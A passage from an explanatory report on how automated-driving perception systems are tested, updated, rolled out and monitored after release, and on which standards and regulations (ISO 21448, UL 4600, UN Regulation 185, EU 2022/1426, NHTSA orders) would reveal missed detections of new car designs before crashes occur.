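- A regression suite of scenes in which earlier versions failed. It never expires, but a good score on it does not estimate the miss rate, because the scenes are not a random sample.

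Someone outside the perception team should hold the sealed test set and record each use. Willers and colleagues recommend collecting test data on different days and in different places from the training data. This matters even more for a new car design, because few of the cars exist. Without this separation, one that parks every night on a street used by a car collecting data may appear many times in both sets.

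The test also has to include enough encounters with the new design. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters without a miss, and the fleet meets the design only 730,000 times in the first year. A manufacturer that wants to release a fix within months will have to accept weaker evidence, such as 30,000 encounters without a miss, which would show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

### Shadow mode and staged rollout

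In *shadow mode*, a car runs the new model on live data while the old model keeps control, and it uploads the scenes in which the two disagree. This repeats the paired test on current roads with the real sensors. It works well for detection, because which model is steering hardly affects whether a camera can see a parked car. It works less well for planning, because the new model's decisions never affect what happens next. The car also needs enough spare computing power to run both models.

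After shadow mode, the manufacturer can release the update to a small part of the fleet and then to more vehicles. The table shows what analysts can learn from a week at each stage if they recognise every miss.

| Cars with the update | Encounters in a week | Misses expected if nothing has changed | Smallest rise likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 15 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 14 million | 154 | 21% |
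| 100,000 | 140 million | 1,540 | 6% |

The first stage can catch a serious fault but not the 10 per cent rise in the example, which the paired test has to rule out beforehand. For a fair comparison, the manufacturer should choose the cars at random, because volunteers tend to be keen drivers with newer cars. It should compare them with cars that keep the old version during the same week, because a week of rain would affect a before-and-after comparison.

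Before the first car receives the update, the manufacturer should also set the criterion for rolling it back. In the first stage, it could return to the old version if the 1,000 cars miss 23 or more vehicles in the week. This rule would trigger a rollback by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the update is no worse, and more than nine times in ten if the miss rate has doubled. A single serious event, such as a failure to brake for a pedestrian in plain view, should stop the rollout regardless of the count.

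Rolling back an update also restores the weakness it was meant to fix, so the interim measures have to return with the old version. The car must keep a working copy of that version. A taxi operator can switch its cars back overnight.

### How much of the safety case to redo

A change to ordinary software usually affects a known part of the program, but retraining changes most of a model's parameters at once, so engineers cannot say which situations it leaves unaffected. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that safety-relevant updates, new cities and new vehicle platforms go through the same analysis as the first release. Waymo judges them by twelve acceptance criteria and afterwards checks its predictions against data from the road. The freeway closures in the autumn of 2026 show why that last check matters, because the cars entered closed lanes again after an update that had passed review.

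For most manufacturers, repeating everything would slow updates and leave known weaknesses on the road for longer. They can use the links between each claim and its evidence to help decide what to repeat. For a retrained camera detector, the list of what to repeat might look like this.

| Evidence in the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Miss rates by slice | Measure again on a sealed test set |
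| Independence of camera and lidar errors | Check again, because the new version may fail in different conditions |
| Settings of on-board alarms | Fit again, because they depend on the detector's scores and features |
| Comparison of rendered and real cars | Repeat on familiar cars |
| Stopping distances | Keep, if the new model runs as fast as the old one |
| Reliability of the sensors and brakes | Keep |

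Engineers can easily overlook the alarm settings when updating the network. A monitor that measures distance from the training data uses the average features of each class, and these averages change whenever the network changes. Keeping the old settings could make the alarms useless without any visible fault. Some updates also need an authority's approval before release.

### Vehicles that fall behind

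A newer model can be too large for an older car's computer. 超电实验室's *主板烧到96℃能煎蛋！特斯拉老车主破大防* (2026) reports that Tesla cars with the third generation of its computer, HW3, stayed on version 12.6 of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a driver assistance system, for 16 months because version 14 was too large for them. HW3 has about 15 per cent of the memory bandwidth of the next generation, HW4, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data, and it limits how large a network can run in real time.

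Tesla then made a smaller copy, v14 Lite, by distillation, in which engineers train a small model to reproduce the output of a large one. Waymo also distils its large models to fit its cars. Early testers received v14 Lite in late June 2026, and a wide release to the Model 3 and Model Y followed on 21 July. Schock (2026) reports in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X* that the older Model S and Model X had to wait until October, and that their version still lacked some parking functions.

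Larger software may overheat old computers. 快科技's *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑* (2026) cites reports on the news site Electrek from owners whose driving computers overheated after Tesla's v14 Lite update. Some had to stop until the computer cooled, and some needed a new one. The same fault had occurred years before v14 Lite, often because of coolant problems, and Tesla has not confirmed a link to the update. If there is one, the wide release in July exposed many more cars to the risk in hot weather than the test had. A staged rollout should therefore include the oldest computers and, where possible, the hottest places.

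Tesla has admitted that its HW3 computer cannot support unsupervised driving, which the company had promised when it sold the cars. About 4 million cars are affected, and 快科技 found no clear plan for replacing their computers or compensating the owners. IT之家 describes v14 Lite as more or less the last version for the chip.

A smaller model probably has less capacity for rare cases, and a small loss in average quality could hide a large loss on unusual cars. For every update, the manufacturer therefore needs a paired test and separate miss rates for each generation of computer.

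Owners who skip one update may also skip later ones, so the cars that most need updates fall further behind. Cars can also lose their connection. When American mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their connected services. A manufacturer can't send wireless updates to such cars or collect their recordings.

Support may end long before the car is scrapped. If a manufacturer updates a car's perception system for ten years and the car lasts 20, it drives its last ten years with a fixed model. At the American rate of replacement, cars built since the last update could make up as much as 56 per cent of the traffic by the end. Many of these would be familiar designs, but the number of unfamiliar ones would keep growing.

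The manufacturer can still test the fixed model without any data from the old cars. It can run the model in a data centre on recordings from newer cars, after adjusting for the different cameras, and measure its miss rate on recent designs. The result can guide what happens to each feature. As with interim measures, emergency braking should normally stay on, while a system that steers and brakes continuously may need a lower maximum speed, or a shutdown once its miss rate passes the threshold. Owners could plan for this if the manufacturer stated the end date for updates when it sold the car.

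## What standards and regulations require after release

The manufacturer in the running example has so far monitored its system by choice, but standards bodies and governments also set requirements for the years after release. Standards describe good engineering practice, and manufacturers follow them voluntarily unless a contract or law makes them binding. Governments can refuse to approve a vehicle, investigate its maker or enforce a recall. For distribution shift, it matters whether a manufacturer that only complied would discover the new design, which its system misses 100 times as often as familiar cars, before anyone was hurt.

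### Three engineering standards

Clause 13 of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a system fault, requires the manufacturer to plan in advance how it will monitor vehicles after release. The manufacturer must then look for hazards, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that were unknown at release, and check whether its assumptions about the surroundings still hold. A car design launched after the training data ended is a clear example of an unknown triggering condition. If the manufacturer finds something, it must reevaluate the risk and act if the risk is no longer acceptable. These duties apply even if there has been no crash.

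Clause 13 gives no sample size, threshold or deadline. A small team that reads customer complaints might satisfy it, even though drivers rarely complain when the system misses a stopped car they were already braking for.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies ISO's safety standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including driver assistance. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. Engineers have to specify, check and maintain their datasets much as they would a physical component, and the safety argument has to cover the AI system in operation as well as in development. It therefore addresses distribution shift more directly than the other two standards, but it leaves the methods and limits to the manufacturer.

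UL 4600, which covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and safety performance indicators whose results feed back into it. A manufacturer that claims to detect vehicles of any make therefore has to choose a measurement that could prove the claim false. If the detector misses new designs, the miss rate for each new design would show this within three months, while the overall miss rate would barely change in five years. Either measurement could look reasonable on paper, so the choice depends largely on whether the assessor thinks to ask about new cars.

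### The United Nations rules for automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADSs). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they contain the same technical requirements but fall under different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and each government decides whether to bring it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, under which authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals.

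Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July and gave them six months to do so. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. GTR 26 has no legal force in a country until its government adopts it, and the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). China's representative said that China's national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

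Both texts require the manufacturer to run a *safety management system*, a set of documented processes and responsibilities for safety during development and after release. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer must also write a safety case arguing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, and describe the ODD, including the other road users expected there. After release, it must monitor the ADS, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use what it learns to refine its hazard analysis.

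Sidley notes that the draft of GTR 26 set no numerical performance limits. An ADS that misses a new car design breaches the general requirement to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An auditor could find the breach by asking for miss rates on recent car designs, but only if someone had measured them.

### Reportable occurrences and recorded data

According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft sets out three kinds of report. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of critical occurrences, sends short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodically reports broader trends from operation.

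The thresholds for individual reports mostly concern past harm. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, they include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. Failing to detect a car would meet neither threshold if no crash followed. The periodic report covers trends, so it could reveal a rise in misses of the new design, but again only if the manufacturer counts misses separately for each design.

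According to draft guidance on the UN rules, proposed in May 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, manufacturers analyse every occurrence but need not always identify a corrective action. This is reasonable, since many occurrences are another driver's fault. But a manufacturer could also analyse three misses of the new design one at a time and attribute each to chance.

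Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-relevant data for authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 amendment that requires camera images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 110 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels 214 metres in seven seconds, so after a collision with a stationary car, the images would show nearly the whole approach. Investigators could work out when the car came into view and compare that with the moment of braking. But when the system misses a car and nothing happens, probably no event starts a recording.

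### The European Union's list of occurrences

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The rules rely on in-service monitoring, in which the manufacturer collects field evidence on safety, and in-service reporting, in which it passes findings to the authorities.

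The 2022 text defines an *occurrence* as a safety-relevant event involving a vehicle with a fully automated driving system (ADS). An occurrence is critical if the ADS was engaged during a collision in which someone needed medical attention, an airbag deployed, or the damage exceeded a threshold. Non-critical occurrences include faults, minor incidents and emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision. The manufacturer must notify the authorities of critical occurrences without delay, report within one month any occurrence that it needs to remedy, and report annually on everything the regulation lists.

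The list covers collisions, driving outside the ODD, failures to reach a minimal risk condition, communication and cybersecurity problems, maintenance faults, unauthorised modifications and the identification of new safety-relevant scenarios. The last item is the most useful for the running example, because a stationary car of an unfamiliar design at the end of a queue is such a scenario even if no collision has occurred.

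In the annual report, the manufacturer has to show that the ADS performs in the field as it did in the pre-release assessment, and that it has dealt with any significant new problem. A manufacturer with a good monitoring plan would have to include the new design, but if the design went on sale just after one report, the next would be almost a year away. The one-month deadline could fall sooner, but the month starts only when the manufacturer recognises a problem that it has to fix.

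### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required crash reports on automated driving and Level 2 systems since 2021. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025. In May 2026, after comments from companies, states and safety groups, it decided to keep the amended version and sought approval to collect the reports for three more years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026).

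The order applies to crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Crash | Vehicle with an ADS | Level 2 vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
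| Lesser damage that is expected to exceed $1,000, or in which the equipped vehicle was alone or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The company's deadline starts when it hears of the crash from any source, including the news, even if it has not verified the facts. This is sensible because evidence disappears quickly. But a manufacturer whose cars don't transmit crash data may never hear of many crashes.

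*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, a statement from Consumer Reports, criticised the loss of most reports of crashes in which a Level 2 car needs towing. In the running example, a Level 2 car that hits a stationary car of the new design at 25 kilometres per hour may well damage its radiator without triggering an airbag or sending anyone to hospital. NHTSA would then receive no report of the crash under the order.

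NHTSA also declined to require reports on near misses or total mileage. It regards the order as an early warning of defects, based on reports of individual crashes, and said these additions would increase the burden on companies. It can still request mileage once it opens an investigation. The present burden is small. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each, or the work of roughly ten full-time employees across about 110 companies.

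Separately from the order, American law requires a manufacturer to report a safety-related defect even if it has not caused a crash. The manufacturer must do so within five working days of determining that the defect exists and affects safety. A defect need not be a broken part, as Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and closed lanes show. A measured miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for one car design could therefore lead to a recall before anyone is hurt. European law also requires manufacturers to correct vehicles that present a serious risk and to inform the authorities.

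The deadline is weak because it depends on what the company knows. A manufacturer that should have recognised a defect can't escape its duty by never reaching a decision. But if nobody measures the miss rate for each design, the defect may not be recognisable until crashes form a pattern.

### Driver assistance and software updates

Far more cars have driver assistance than an ADS. In a letter to NHTSA in May 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation said Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025. Waymo's driverless fleet had 4,488 vehicles that November.

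UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect on 22 September 2024 and governs systems that give drivers continuous help with steering and speed. Much of it concerns keeping drivers engaged and warning them if their attention slips. Manufacturers must also monitor these systems in use and report to the approval authority, with a focus on safety-critical occurrences. If a system misses the new design but an attentive driver brakes for it, no such occurrence has taken place, so regular reports would probably not mention the design until a driver failed to react.

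Automatic emergency braking falls outside both Regulation No. 171 and the American order because it acts only for a moment. The UN rules for it rely on pre-approval tests, and these tests change slowly. In November 2026, the group revising the rules agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. According to meeting notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the new version should enter into force in September 2028, with transitional periods until 2030 or 2031. In that time, a new car design can go from launch to 300,000 cars on the road.

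UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for driver assistance and automated driving. The manufacturer must track which software its approved vehicles carry, assess before each update whether it affects safety or an approved function, and tell owners what the update changes. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Some updates need an extension of the vehicle's approval before release.

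The manufacturer would not discover the new design through these duties, because they begin only once it has decided to change something. The regulation also prescribes no regression test for perception, so an update that fixed detection of the new design but increased misses of familiar cars by a tenth could comply. However, engineers can use the software records to calculate miss rates for each version and count the cars that still lack a fix.

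### How late a crash report would be

We can work out the timing from the example's figures. The table gives cumulative totals since the new design's launch for a fleet of 100,000 equipped vehicles. As before, 1 miss in 1,000 leads to a crash if a driver is watching the road, and 1 in 20 if nobody is.

| Time since launch | Misses of the new design | Expected crashes with a driver watching | Expected crashes with nobody watching |
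|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 1 year | 730 | 0.7 | 37 |
| 2 years | 3,000 | 3 | 150 |

With driver assistance, the chance of at least one crash with the new design in the first year is only about 52 per cent. The same fleet would have about 73 crashes after missing familiar cars, so a crash with the new design would be one report among many. Some of those crashes would not be reportable. The report form would probably not help much, since the struck car's model is likely to appear only in the written description, if at all.

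An analyst who knew how common the design was could calculate that, if the system missed it no more often than familiar cars, the expected number of crashes with it across the fleet in the first year would be 0.007. Even one crash would then be surprising enough to justify a closer look. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts mean little without them. Those figures would help to compare fleets, but detecting a problem with the new design would also require registration figures for each car model.

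Without a driver watching the road, the first crash would probably happen within two months. The problem would therefore become apparent sooner in the driverless fleet than in the driver assistance fleet, but only because people would be hurt sooner.

| Duty | What starts it | Would it reveal the new design before a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 clause 13 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Findings from field monitoring | Yes, if the manufacturer checks new designs |
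| UL 4600 | An indicator that crosses its threshold | Yes, if an indicator covers new designs |
| UN rules for an ADS: individual reports | Mainly injury or serious damage | Very unlikely |
| UN rules for an ADS: periodic reports | The calendar | Only if the manufacturer measures misses by design |
| EU 2022/1426: annual report | The calendar | Only if the manufacturer measures misses by design, and up to a year late |
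| UN Regulation No. 171: reports on driver assistance | Safety-critical occurrences and the calendar | Unlikely |
| US crash reporting order | A crash | No |
| US defect report | The manufacturer's finding of a defect | Yes, if it measures misses by design |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | A software update | No |

Every duty that could reveal a design problem early depends on a measurement that the manufacturer is not required to make. Authorities can enforce crash reporting more easily because they can check for missing reports against police records and news stories. But when a perception system fails to detect a car and no collision follows, there is no outside record to check.

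### Amendments proposed in October 2026

Governments began discussing changes to the UN rules for an ADS before Regulation No. 185 took effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence and leading safety performance indicators at a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. It also asked for a plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and an explicit link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. The United Kingdom pointed out that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent, and that some reporting templates lack rows or conflict with each other.

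Of these, leading indicators would help most with the new design, because they don't require a crash. The Commission presented a study that tested two candidates on SHRP2, a set of recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The study scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

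Those results come from recordings in which researchers could determine the other vehicle's position. An ADS would normally calculate both indicators from its own detections, which leave out any car it missed. To reveal complete misses, an amendment would also have to require manufacturers to recalculate the indicators from auto-labelled recordings.

Japan raised a different concern, that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash involving an end-to-end system, or to reproduce the crash. This is a problem for any rule under which a manufacturer should trace an occurrence to its root cause and correct it.

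None of this will be quick. The working group's plan foresees intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

### The dispute over outcome-based rules

The UN rules mostly define a result and let the manufacturer show how it achieves it. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). One reason is that a safety case can serve both the European system, in which authorities approve a vehicle before sale, and the American one, in which manufacturers certify their own. Manufacturers also want freedom to choose their technology. The Alliance argues that performance-based rules have let companies innovate for decades, and that heavy documentation could slow the updates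 that make an ADS safer.

Distribution shift is another reason for this approach. A fixed test goes out of date as traffic changes. For example, the foam Ford Fiesta is still used as a test target although the real car is no longer produced. A duty to remain as safe as a competent driver covers new car designs without anyone having to amend a test.

Consumer Reports replies that a comparison with a hypothetical driver means little unless someone sets objective criteria. It also wants independent experts or NHTSA to evaluate safety cases, because otherwise the company alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance agrees that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful human driver", and would prefer to develop scenario-based criteria first. The draft guidance lets manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark and does not treat any approach as better than another,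 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

The two sides disagree more sharply about who should check. The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use internal reviewers, provided they are sufficiently separate, because outside reviewers would need access to trade secrets and qualified ones are scarce. It also warns that no authority has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules foresee. Both points are fair, but neither justifies letting a company choose which slices an authority sees.

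In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect other road users as well as a person would, and another 20 per cent supported it somewhat. A permanent list of test objects would have the same weakness as the foam car. An authority could avoid this by choosing the objects each year from recently launched vehicles and not announcing them in advance. A track test could find only severe weaknesses, but it would not depend on the manufacturer's choice of measurements.

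A less burdensome step would be to require manufacturers to report miss rates for car designs launched since the training data ended. NHTSA's objection to near-miss reports is reasonable if companies have to describe each event, since the example's fleet raises 219,000 on-board alarms a day. The objection is weaker for a summary, because a quarterly table with one row for each new design would take up a few pages, and the manufacturer in the example already has the figures.

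Manufacturers have a legal reason to be wary of producing such figures. The Alliance warns that safety cases, incident analyses and recorded data would give plaintiffs in American lawsuits a large body of evidence, and it asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. A company that has measured a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for one design could have that number used against it in court, while a competitor that never measured its own rate would not face that risk. Legal protection would reduce this disadvantage but could also keep relevant evidence from people who were hurt. Requiring every manufacturer to measure and report the rate would remove the advantage of not knowing it.
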